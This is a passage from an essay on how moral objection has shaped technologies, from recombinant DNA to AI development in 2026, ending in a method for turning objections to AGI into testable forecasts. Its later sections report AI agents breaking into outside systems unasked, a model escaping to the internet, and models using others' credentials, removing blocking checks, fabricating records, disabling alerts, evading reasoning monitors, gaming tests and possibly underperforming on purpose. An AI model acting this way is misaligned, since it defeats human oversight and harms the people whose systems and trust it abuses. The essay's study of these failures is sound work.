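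About 150 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide what to do next. They agreed to resume most of the work, with precautions matched to the estimated danger of each experiment. Low-risk experiments needed little more than ordinary care, riskier ones needed a sealed laboratory and bacteria too weak to survive outside it, and the most dangerous ones had to wait. The National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, turned these recommendations into rules in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen.

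The scientists had objected to going ahead before a definite condition was met, so they could end the pause when it was met, after about seven months. The organisers also left biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people off the agenda, which let the scientists decide how to work safely without first settling whether it was right to alter the genes of living things.

The biologists may also have paused their work to protect themselves. They worked in the same rooms as the bacteria. Lawyers at the meeting warned them that they might be liable for any harm, and many feared that politicians would write stricter rules if they didn't write their own. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, did temporarily halt some of the work at Harvard and MIT. Self-interest and conscience were both reasons for a short pause, so we can't tell from this case which was stronger.

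It helped that most of the researchers depended on public money. In 2008 Berg advised scientists to agree on rules with the public early, because it would be too late once companies dominated a field.

### Editing children

Changing the DNA of an embryo changes every cell of the person it becomes, and that person's children may inherit the change. At an international summit in 2015, the organisers said it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until the safety problems were solved and society broadly agreed that the use was appropriate. Ten years later, the *Statement on Superintelligence* set two very similar conditions.

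In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of human embryos despite moral objections to doing so. He had tried to make twin girls resistant to HIV, which their father carried, although doctors already had a simple way to prevent him from passing it on to them. A third child with edited genes was born the following year. Several scientists abroad had known something of his plans but did not stop him.

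After He Jiankui announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies in 2018, scientists who had thought him reckless said so at once, and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. China later made it a crime to implant an edited embryo. In 2020 Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 countries prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy and that none expressly allowed it. By the end of 2025 nobody else had announced such a birth. The norm against the practice did not stop He Jiankui, but his punishment made it less attractive for others to follow him.

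Scientists may also have held back because there was little to gain. Most couples who risk passing on a serious disease can have their embryos tested and choose a healthy one, which is safer than editing. If that is the main reason, the norm should weaken as editing improves. Companies are beginning to pursue embryo editing. In 2025 the start-up Preventive raised about $30 million to study it, with backing from Sam Altman and the cryptocurrency billionaire Brian Armstrong. Preventive said it would find out whether editing could be made safe before anyone used it to start a pregnancy. Another company, Manhattan Genomics, hopes to correct inherited diseases in embryos. Also in 2025, three organisations representing scientists and companies in gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium on such editing.

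### What the successes share

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, who runs the research group AI Impacts, lists technologies that people could have pursued but largely didn't. They include human cloning, geoengineering, gene drives (which spread a gene through a wild population), nuclear power and new recreational drugs. She uses the list to dispute the common belief that nobody ever turns down a valuable technology.

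The list refutes that belief, but it mixes moral objections with other obstacles. Nuclear power, for example, has suffered from high costs as well as protests. And stopping a technology isn't always a success. In one of Grace's examples, American regulators effectively halted human trials of vaccines against group A streptococcus from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the bacterium was killing about half a million people a year.

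A list of things people resisted also can't show how often resistance fails. In October 1949 the scientists who advised the American government on nuclear weapons recommended against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi called it "an evil thing considered in any light". They suggested inviting other nations to promise not to build one either, and pointed out that a test would be easy to detect. Three months later President Truman, who knew that the Soviet Union had recently tested an atomic bomb, ordered the work to continue.

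Objectors also failed to stop test-tube babies. In 1971 Britain's Medical Research Council refused to fund Robert Edwards and Patrick Steptoe, partly on ethical grounds. They found private money, the first baby was born healthy in 1978, and most of the opposition faded. Governments at The Hague did agree in 1899 not to drop explosives from balloons for five years, but Germany, France and Russia wouldn't sign when the ban came up for renewal in 1907.

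Moral objection seems more likely to change behaviour when everyone knows what counts as a violation, others can see one, few people are capable of one, and those people give up little by holding back.

| | Can others see a breach? | Who could do it? | Cost of holding back | The line | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slave trade | Often, by searching ships | Any seafaring nation | High | Carrying slaves by sea | Ended after 60 years of British pressure |
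| Nuclear attack | At once | One state at first, now nine | Low in most wars | Any use in war | Has held since 1945 |
| Recombinant DNA | Usually, when researchers publish | Few laboratories | A short delay | Listed experiments | Held, then lifted |
| Edited babies | Only if someone tells | Many skilled biologists | Low so far | Starting a pregnancy | One known offender |
| Hydrogen bomb | Yes, if tested | Two states | High, officials thought | Building one | Failed |
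| Bombs from the air | At once | Few, then many | Low in 1899, high by 1914 | Dropping explosives | Failed |
| Test-tube babies | Usually | Few, then many | High for infertile couples | Fertilising an egg outside the body | Failed |

How much a country has to give up seems to matter most. Fermi and Rabi proposed a clear limit on the hydrogen bomb, a test would have been visible, and only two countries mattered. Truman still went ahead because he thought the Soviet Union would gain too much if he held back. The governments at The Hague readily gave up bombing from balloons while it barely worked. The slave trade is the exception, since Britain gave up a great deal and had dozens of nations to police, but it was strong enough to make others share the sacrifice.

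Seven cases picked with hindsight can't establish a rule, however, and moral objection can itself affect how much is lost by holding back. If officers think a weapon is shameful, they stop designing versions they could use on a battlefield and stop training soldiers to fire them. After thirty years the weapon is of little use, and a historian may conclude that nobody gave up much by not using it. Tannenwald thinks something like this happened with nuclear weapons. Embryo editing may be a better test, because companies are now spending money to make it worth having.

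## What moral objection has done to AI development so far

Moral objection faces a harder test in AI than in embryo editing, because companies already earn billions from AI and each expects its rivals to carry on. Before 2026, objectors had won one clear victory, over a single contract, and had failed to get a six-month pause.

### A contract and a letter

In 2017 the Pentagon hired Google for Project Maven, which used software to identify vehicles and other objects in drone video. The next spring, several thousand employees signed a letter telling their chief executive that Google should not be in the business of war, and about a dozen resigned. In June 2018 managers told staff that Google would let the contract lapse the following year. The company also published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

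Google's 2018 decision not to renew its Project Maven contract is hard to explain without its employees' objection, since nothing had gone wrong with the software. But the Pentagon went to other contractors for the software, which analyzed drone footage. By 2024 it had agreed to pay one of them, Palantir, up to $480 million for a larger version of the system. In February 2025, Google dropped the promise it had made nearly seven years earlier not to develop AI for weapons.

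The open letter of March 2023 asked AI laboratories to halt for six months, which Yudkowsky thought too short, and to use the time to write shared safety rules that outside experts would audit. More than 30,000 people signed, but no laboratory paused. Sam Altman did say that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time, but he was correcting a mistake in an early draft of the letter, not agreeing to it. Elon Musk signed the letter and announced a new AI company less than four months later.

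The signatories did prompt public discussion. In May 2023 the heads of the main AI laboratories signed the statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and in November, at a summit in Britain, 28 countries acknowledged that AI could cause catastrophic harm.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, still thinks a pause in 2023 would have been pointless. He wrote that the models of that year were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own, so studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Karnofsky thought the models were well worth studying even then.

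Two months after the letter, the psychologist Geoffrey Miller forecast that a moral backlash could succeed where formal requests for a pause had failed. He argued that people treat harmful things as evil in order to limit them, and that they would come to see AI researchers much as they see arms dealers once AI had taken enough jobs, disgusted enough people with its uses in pornography, or helped somebody commit a massacre. Researchers would then change careers, investors would sell, suppliers would refuse to deal with the laboratories, and legislators would find it easy to pass a ban. He thought this would make AGI much less likely to arrive by 2043. He called the chance of such a backlash fairly high but gave no number.

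### February to September 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped from its safety policy a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor (2026), in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, reported that the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's leaders knew the moral arguments well. But a promise to pause is easy to make while a pause looks unlikely, and by 2026 keeping it might have meant falling behind.

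By June Anthropic was urging leading laboratories to consider slowing down, because AI systems might soon improve themselves without human help. A column in the Macau Daily Times, *Anthropic discovers that if, someone builds ASI, we all die*, described the appeal that month. In July AI staff published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Amodei used the same phrase for his own plan in September and linked to the letter.

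Over the summer OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that AI agents had got into other organisations' computer systems without permission, in several cases during security tests. OpenAI then paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios (2026) reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. Anthropic (2026) said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training for several weeks.

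In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic. *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*, from Global News, reports that he warned that AI companies were "gambling with our lives", which is a complaint about consent. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic and did not resign, wrote publicly that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent.

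Amodei's essay followed on 12 September. He wrote that two things had convinced him that companies must improve their models more slowly. One was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. The other was that OpenAI's agents had attacked systems nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents might take over much of the internet.

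He wanted companies to let outside evaluators work among their staff, democratic countries to coordinate limits on the rate of progress, and governments to seek a wider agreement with authoritarian states. He did not propose halting training. Anthropic committed to letting in outside evaluators whatever its rivals did.

On 20 September an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. The company suspended training of its most capable models. It then had teams of agents look for ways out of its research systems, fixed the weaknesses they found, and resumed training on 1 October, as The Tribune reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests the model had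 not reliably stayed within what its users authorised, according to Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

### Two bills and an accord

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill on 8 September to ban superintelligence in Britain. ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for such bans, drafted it. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) explains that the ban would cover any AI system that could seriously damage national security by disabling or evading the authorities. This definition avoids having to decide how intelligent a machine is, but a court would have to judge what a system could do before it had done it.

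Three days after Coxon's warning, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill. The government answered that a ban was not the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). Bills from individual members rarely become law without government help. Sobel's bill was due for its second reading on 13 November, and *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* (Mondaq) described it as unlikely to get much further.

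In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further than Sobel with a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI. The pause would cover any system trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, roughly the scale of GPT-4, and would last until a new federal department had enough staff and had written safety rules. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026) described both versions of the bill as still in committee after the November elections. If neither passes before the new Congress meets in January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill.

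The pause fits the readiness objection because it would end once the country had met a condition, but the ban doesn't, because no amount of preparation would lift it. The ban's scope is also uncertain. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes a summary that counts systems as superintelligent even if they only match people across a broad range of tasks, which would make AGI illegal too. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that the sponsors themselves describe AI already in use as having the traits they want to forbid.

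On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised internal controls and outside auditors, and Amodei welcomed the accord as support for steps like his own. But it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. A company that broke its word would suffer only embarrassment, so the accord's effect depends on how much its signatories care about their reputations.

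Religious leaders also objected. Pope Leo XIV said in May 2025, two days after his election, that he had chosen his name partly because Leo XIII had faced the first industrial revolution and AI was bringing a new one. He has since called for slowing AI so that it doesn't harm humanity, according to Barbara Reynolds, a minister and newspaper columnist. She also reported that the National Black Church Initiative, a coalition of some 150,000 Black and Latino religious communities, had asked Congress to slow work on superintelligence. Amodei didn't mention the pope or the coalition in his two reasons.

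### November

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and Anthropic went public on the 19th. It raised $81.3 billion in the largest initial public offering in history, as UA.News reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

That month Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in a post that superintelligence was arriving and that people shouldn't accept a "handover" of society to machines. He asked the industry to reconsider its belief that superintelligence was inevitable. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that Sanders and other politicians used the post to demand a ban. It also quoted the statistician Will Fithian, who pointed out that Wang had not said Meta would slow down or that governments should force it to.

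On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He also said the company would wait 14 days after training a model that advanced the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asked for laws imposing such speed limits on everyone. He still called a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

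Hours later Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called for limits on how far superintelligence could surpass people. OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrendered human control, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). This is a strong moral commitment, but it doesn't require OpenAI to give anything up until the company faces that choice. Diario TI pointed out in *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* that the two men hadn't said where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that crossed it.

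### What made them stop

Companies' explanations for their restraint are weak evidence of why they held back, because every company wants to look careful. It helps to ask what each would probably have done if nobody had argued that building AGI was wrong.

| Act of restraint | Reason the company gave | What had just happened | Without the moral argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google leaves Maven, 2018 | Staff objections | Thousands signed, some resigned | It would probably have stayed |
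| OpenAI's August pause | Safety work | Its agents had broken into outside systems | Probably a pause |
| OpenAI's September pause | Security repairs | A model had reached the internet | Probably much the same pause |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in safety tests | The model had exceeded its authority in tests | Probably at least a delay |
| Anthropic delays its next model | Better security and alignment | No incident of its own, it said | Perhaps no delay |

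OpenAI's September pause is the easiest to explain without moral objection. The company stopped when a model got out and restarted once it had made repairs. It later said that the pause had a "real competitive cost", but leaving the weakness alone could have done the business more harm.

Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra also made commercial sense, because few customers want an agent that goes beyond its instructions. Still, a less worried company might have released it with a warning.

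Anthropic's delay is harder to explain this way. Amodei said it was not prompted by a security incident or any credible concern that one had occurred, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. The company moved more than 100 people from its core capabilities teams to alignment and safety. It had selfish reasons to protect the new model, since a thief who copied it could take billions of dollars' worth of work. But a company that cared only about theft would have had less reason to delay for alignment.

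Amodei had also said publicly in September that AI companies must slow down. If Anthropic had then trained its next model on schedule, its critics would have quoted him for months. Moral argument can influence people this way even after their convictions weaken, because they have already stated those convictions in public.

Zvi Mowshowitz warned in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that circumstances sometimes force Anthropic to do the right thing in ways outsiders can't see. He also thought the company had only partly kept its promise to give evaluators the same access as employees, because it had trade secrets to protect. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, described a run of hacks and computer failures that had alarmed people that autumn. Even if Anthropic had no incident of its own, this news may have influenced its directors.

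### The incidents and the arguments

The simplest account of 2026 is that the incidents of AI misbehavior changed people's minds after objectors had spent years failing to persuade anyone. The moral arguments were all available in 2023, when no laboratory paused, and in February 2026, when Anthropic loosened its policy. Within weeks of the July incident, OpenAI had paused some of its training. Sanders's office cited the incidents as the reason for his bill, and Amodei cited OpenAI's incident as one of his two reasons for slowing down.

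But someone still had to decide what the misbehaviour meant. People are more likely to act on a warning sign if someone has already explained its significance. Amodei admitted that people could easily dismiss what OpenAI's agents had done, because nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. He was alarmed by what more capable agents might do if they behaved the same way. That concern depends on a theory about where the behaviour leads, and people who objected to AGI had been offering one for two decades.

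The companies' different reactions support this second account. Meta had an incident of its own, which apparently led it to delay a model. Mark Zuckerberg said the delay was over safety and security concerns, but he implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down, according to *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (ETV Bharat, 2026).

Logan Kilpatrick of Google also said in September that the company was seeing early signs of AI improving AI. Google then released four new models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Amodei treated the same trend as his first reason for slowing down. The two companies' different reactions suggest that the facts alone did not settle the matter.

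Objectors had also prepared before the incidents. Anthropic was urging caution in June, before the incident at OpenAI. ControlAI had been showing American legislators a draft bill for months, as its head, Andrea Miotti, wrote in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*. Bills in both countries were in the news by 8 September, when Perrigo (2026) published *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, so legislators didn't need Amodei's essay to start work. Without those preparations, the same incidents might have led to hearings about computer security instead.

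Most likely, the incidents caused OpenAI's pauses almost by themselves, while the bills and Amodei's call for slower progress depended on both the incidents and the earlier arguments. Anthropic's November delay probably owed the most to argument. These are judgements about a single sequence of events, since nobody can rerun the year without Yudkowsky or without the July incident.

Even where argument mattered, it was mostly empirical. Objectors had told people what to expect from capable agents, and Amodei already knew that it would be bad if those agents caused a catastrophe. The moral part is clearest in Coxon's resignation and in what some employees said when they backed Sanders's bill. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) that Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said superintelligence could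 go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games", an objection that better odds wouldn't answer.

### How much slower

Amodei called six weeks a "very substantial" delay, because the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. The pause may hurt Anthropic a good deal, but it will hardly delay AGI. If Anthropic accounts for 20 per cent of the world's progress and its rivals make up for 80 per cent of whatever it stops doing, then six weeks of doing nothing would delay AGI by about 1.7 days (42 × 0.2 × 0.2). And Anthropic has not stopped everything, since its smaller research projects continue.

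This calculation leaves out any effect on other companies. Amodei says that when recruits choose Anthropic for some responsible practice and tell the companies they turned down, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He is not a neutral witness, and Mowshowitz suspected that some candidates praise the practice because they want to fit in. But if every other laboratory copied the six-week delay as well, AI development worldwide would be delayed by six weeks.

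Many critics would still find that far too little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, welcomed Amodei's proposals but thought making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wanted America to pause research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China.

Others think companies have already slowed too much. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, the LessWrong writer wolajacy (2026) argued that a pause would frighten investors, end the boom that pays for progress and perhaps postpone superintelligence forever. The writer thought this worse than a moderate risk of extinction, reasoning that without superintelligence everyone now alive will die anyway. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of a video start-up, objected instead that Amodei's laws would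 let the leading companies write their own rules and shut out competitors, and that Amodei had not considered who would restrain the officials with power over AI.

The most powerful opponent of binding limits is President Trump, who told the United Nations in September that America rejected any "globalist scheme to control AI". His administration has ruled out requiring companies to get a licence before releasing a model. Vice President J. D. Vance sounded less sure when he told AI companies that "if you're building Frankenstein, stop".

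### Miller's forecast so far

Miller's prediction about the backlash runs until 2043, so it is too early to say that he was wrong. But so far the backlash has cut off very little of the resources he said it would.

He expected stigma to drive researchers away. Coxon left, and several current employees endorsed a bill that would make much of their industry's work illegal, but Amodei says many of the people who joined Anthropic did so because of its reputation for responsibility. Moral concern may be moving researchers between laboratories more than out of the field. The writer Ruxandra Teslo, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *Being Against Handoverism*, says some people in Silicon Valley want an outside force to stop them because they feel they can't stop on their own, and these people are still working.

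Miller's least accurate prediction was about investment. He thought investors would shun AI companies, as many already shun tobacco and weapons. Instead, they gave Anthropic $81.3 billion two months after its chief executive publicly worried about agents taking over the internet.

He also expected suppliers to withdraw. The nearest thing to this has been local opposition to data centres. *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026) reports that Americans voted on about 45 local data centre measures in November and passed about 33 that restricted the centres. However, the voters were mostly worried about electricity bills, noise and strain on local services, and they might not object to AGI being built elsewhere.

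Miller did better on public opinion. Rob Wiblin reported in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that 67 per cent of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and only 2 per cent too slowly. Four in five Americans, including almost 80 per cent of Republicans, want the government to keep safety rules even if those rules slow development. Wiblin wants stricter laws himself, and people can dislike the pace of AI because of their jobs or their children's homework, but the margin is still very large.

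The issue has not yet divided voters by party the way climate change did. Signers of the October 2025 statement ranged from Steve Bannon, who advised Trump, to Susan Rice, who advised Obama. Some of the sharpest disagreement is among people on the left. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, quoted in Common Dreams, said there was no risk of superintelligence coming and that the danger was the "technofascists" who control the software.

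Wiblin guessed that AI was the fourth or fifth most important reason for the Democrats' victory. He expected the new Congress to agree on modest measures, such as making companies protect their models from theft. A ban is much less likely, because Trump can veto it until his term ends in January 2029. To override a veto, the Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican members of the House.

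Public objection may come too late. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September, said in November that there was about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year, and asked companies to pause some of their work on capabilities. A Japanese report on HeadTopics (2026) noted that he was speaking for himself. In 2023, one of Miller's readers had worried that AGI would take away the public's power to object too soon after the public became aware of it.

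## Turning the objection into forecasts that could fail

Critics can check Miller's forecast of a backlash because he said what researchers, investors and suppliers would do, and gave a year. Most people who say that humanity isn't ready for AGI give their critics much less to check. If AGI arrives and nothing terrible happens, they can say we were lucky, and if it doesn't arrive, they can say the danger is still ahead.

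An objector who wants to do better can take six steps:

1. Say exactly what counts as AGI, and by what date it might arrive.
2. Replace "ready" with conditions that other people can observe.
3. Estimate how much likelier a catastrophe is if AGI arrives before those conditions hold.
4. Choose earlier events that would raise or lower that estimate.
5. Say which results would make her withdraw the objection, and ask the builder which would make him stop.
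6. State the moral premise that is left over.

Suppose that an objector called Ines goes through these steps with Walter, who runs an AGI laboratory.

### From a slogan to numbers

These forecasts need a definition of AGI first, because the date depends heavily on it. In late July 2026, forecasters on Metaculus, a website that collects predictions from the public, expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028 and the first "general AI" in October 2032. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports a median expert forecast of 2050, assuming AGI arrives this century. But the institute asked about AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, so some of the difference comes from the definition.

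Ines and Walter settle on a system that can do any job done at a computer at least as well as a typical professional, and they set the end of 2032 as the deadline. If nobody has built such a system by then, Ines's forecasts about it lapse and count as neither right nor wrong.

Readiness can be technical, institutional, moral or procedural. Ines picks one condition for each except the moral kind:

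- Outside evaluators can tell from tests, to within 10 percentage points, how often a new model will behave safely in real use.
- Every country with a leading laboratory has a public body with the legal power to inspect any model and stop its release.
- Most people polled in each of those countries agree that companies should build AGI.

She can't think of any observation that would show people knew what goals to give the machines, so she leaves that for the last step. If all three conditions hold when AGI arrives, she will count humanity as ready.

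Pollsters haven't asked quite the question Ines needs answered. In polls, most Americans say that superintelligence should wait and that AI is advancing too quickly, but someone could hold both views and still accept AGI. She would have to commission her own poll, and respondents in China might not answer candidly.

Next they define a catastrophe as AI killing at least a tenth of humanity within five years of AGI's arrival. They put the chance of a catastrophe at 20 per cent if AGI arrives before humanity is ready, and 4 per cent if it arrives afterwards. They give even odds that humanity will be ready in time, which makes the overall risk 12 per cent. These figures are only illustrative, and even odds are probably generous to Walter.

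### Choosing what to watch

Nobody could score a forecast of extinction afterwards. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a series of questions about AI risk, asks whether AI will reduce the human population to below 5,000 before 2100, but forecasters who correctly answered yes could not be rewarded. Even Ines's milder catastrophe would come too late to be a useful test, so she needs events that people can check in the next year or two.

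The Forecasting Research Institute uses conditional trees to find early events that would make a distant outcome, such as extinction caused by AI, more or less likely. Interviewers ask an expert what could happen by 2030 that would change her mind, and what she would watch for after that. Skilled forecasters then estimate how likely each event is, and how likely extinction would be if it did or didn't happen. An event is worth watching if those last two estimates are far apart and the event itself is neither very likely nor very unlikely.

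McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, interviewed 21 AI experts this way. The resulting questions about events before 2030 were on average about nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting websites. That is encouraging, but the study measured how much forecasters *expected* to learn from the answers, and nobody yet knows whether the events foreshadow extinction.

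Four of the best questions are now on Metaculus. One, which few objectors would have thought to ask, is whether revenue from deep learning will keep doubling every two years until 2030.

The same event may alarm one person and not another. When the institute brought sceptics and worried experts together to argue about AI risk, the worried experts mostly wanted to see how alignment research went, while the sceptics were more interested in lethal technologies and real demonstrations of harmful AI. According to *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the sceptics usually weren't persuaded by theoretical arguments but would respond to a demonstration that confirmed one.

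One question that did matter to both groups was whether independent evaluators would find, before 2030, that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. If they did, the sceptics would worry more, and if they didn't, the worried experts would worry less. For at least half the people in each group, the institute found a question at least 5 to 10 per cent as informative as an oracle's answer on whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe. The answer to such a question would come decades before anyone could be certain about the catastrophe itself.

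Walter could also take Ines's tree and put in his own probabilities, as *All forecasting is conditional forecasting* recommends. If he gets a much lower risk, they can look for the branch where their probabilities differ. But if he thinks she has left out the events that matter most, they disagree about how the world works, and comparing percentages won't help much.

*AI safety forecasting questions* (2023) offers a long list of ready-made questions, including some on warning signs and the effects of slowing AI down. An objector should probably first read its section on how people worried about AI could do harm by getting things wrong.

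### Agents that do damage unasked

Ines's first forecast is about unauthorised actions:

*Before 1 January 2028, a developer, regulator or court will confirm that an AI agent in ordinary commercial use broke into another organisation's computers, although nobody had told it to attack anything, and did at least $10 million of damage.*

She included commercial use and the damage so that a repeat of the 2026 break-ins wouldn't be enough to make the forecast come true.

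Agents still do things nobody asked for, and one could cost somebody $10 million without being malicious. OpenAI gives AI auditors a lot of computing power to look for faults in its models, and Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) lists some of what they found. Models used other people's credentials to finish a task, removed checks that were blocking their progress and made up records without telling the user. In an earlier case inside the company, a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to cover monitoring notifications too, and switched off security alerts.

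People are also finding it harder to catch agents misbehaving. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests advanced models before their release. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, its researchers Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the model properties that make this oversight possible. They found that many were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

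One way to oversee a model is to read the reasoning it writes out before it acts. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November and reported in its system card, a document describing the model's abilities and dangers, that in some tests it was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading this monitoring (quoted in Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). It was also the first model OpenAI had released that met the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. Mowshowitz argued that because tests become more misleading as models improve, a new model that only matches the old one's alignment scores is probably less aligned.

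Models from different companies vary widely in how often they exploit loopholes to score well without really doing a task. Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, measured a rate of 0.8 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Any company's agent could make Ines's forecast come true, so she should pay more attention to the worst widely used product than to the best.

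She puts the chance of a costly break-in at 60 per cent if humanity is on course to be unready and 20 per cent if it is on course to be ready, because in that case companies would already be getting better at controlling their agents.

### Whether tests still show how a model behaves

Her next forecast concerns the tests themselves:

*In the last comparison that researchers publish before 1 January 2029, the rate at which a leading developer's newest model behaves safely will differ by more than 10 percentage points between safety tests and similar real use.*

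If nobody publishes a comparison for a model released in 2028, she will count the forecast as true, because people shouldn't rely on tests that nobody has checked.

This forecast would have come true in 2026. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) examines what six models did when they came across a warning during a long task. It compares a safety test with similar situations in anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

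This is the reverse of the usual fear that a model will behave well only while someone is watching. The models' written reasoning described the run as a test in 57 to 84 per cent of test runs and in fewer than a quarter of real ones. But the failures seem to have come from misunderstanding what the test was for. Models succeeded 61 per cent of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but only 23 per cent of the time when they thought they were supposed to resist malicious instructions planted in the task, presumably because they took the warning for a trick.

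Hsu and Arnesen tested this in an experiment. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's correct purpose changed its score substantially, and telling it a wrong purpose changed the score substantially in the opposite direction. They used only six models, and matched the tests to real cases only roughly.

Another experiment suggests that tests can also make a model look better than it is. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave two of Anthropic's models a task that tempted them to cheat. Telling the models at the start of the prompt that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 per cent, but Fable 5.1's only from 57 to 53. peralice did the work in a couple of days and called it very tentative. Still, it is a good reason for Ines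 to count a gap in either direction.

It also makes Gray Swan's figures harder to interpret. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated less than any other model, but OpenAI reported that it showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra had. It may have cheated less because it is unusually honest or because it is good at recognising when it is being checked.

The problem extends across companies and countries. Anthropic said in its 2026 risk report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe (Kumari, *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*). It added that a model could deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, for example to reduce monitoring. In June, Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models had gone within months from almost never noticing tests to noticing them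 nearly as often as American models.

Developers are trying to make tests more realistic. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes testing how a new model responds to real conversations with identifying details removed. That should help, but the company has since warned that models can spot small inconsistencies even in these simulations, and that the next generation of models may recognise tests that the current one does not. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) says that a model that recognises a test could lead people to overestimate or underestimate how often it will misbehave.

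Ines would rather not depend on developers to report their own gaps. In November the research organisation Transluce said in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it would spend six weeks inside the company, examining how well OpenAI's alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception. If such assessments become routine, outside researchers could settle her forecast.

She estimates a 90 per cent chance that tests will still be off by more than 10 points if humanity is on course to be unready, and a 40 per cent chance if it isn't.

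### A binding agreement

Her last forecast is about governments:

*Before 1 January 2029, an agreement will be in force that legally binds both the United States and China to limit the training of advanced AI and lets inspectors check that they comply.*

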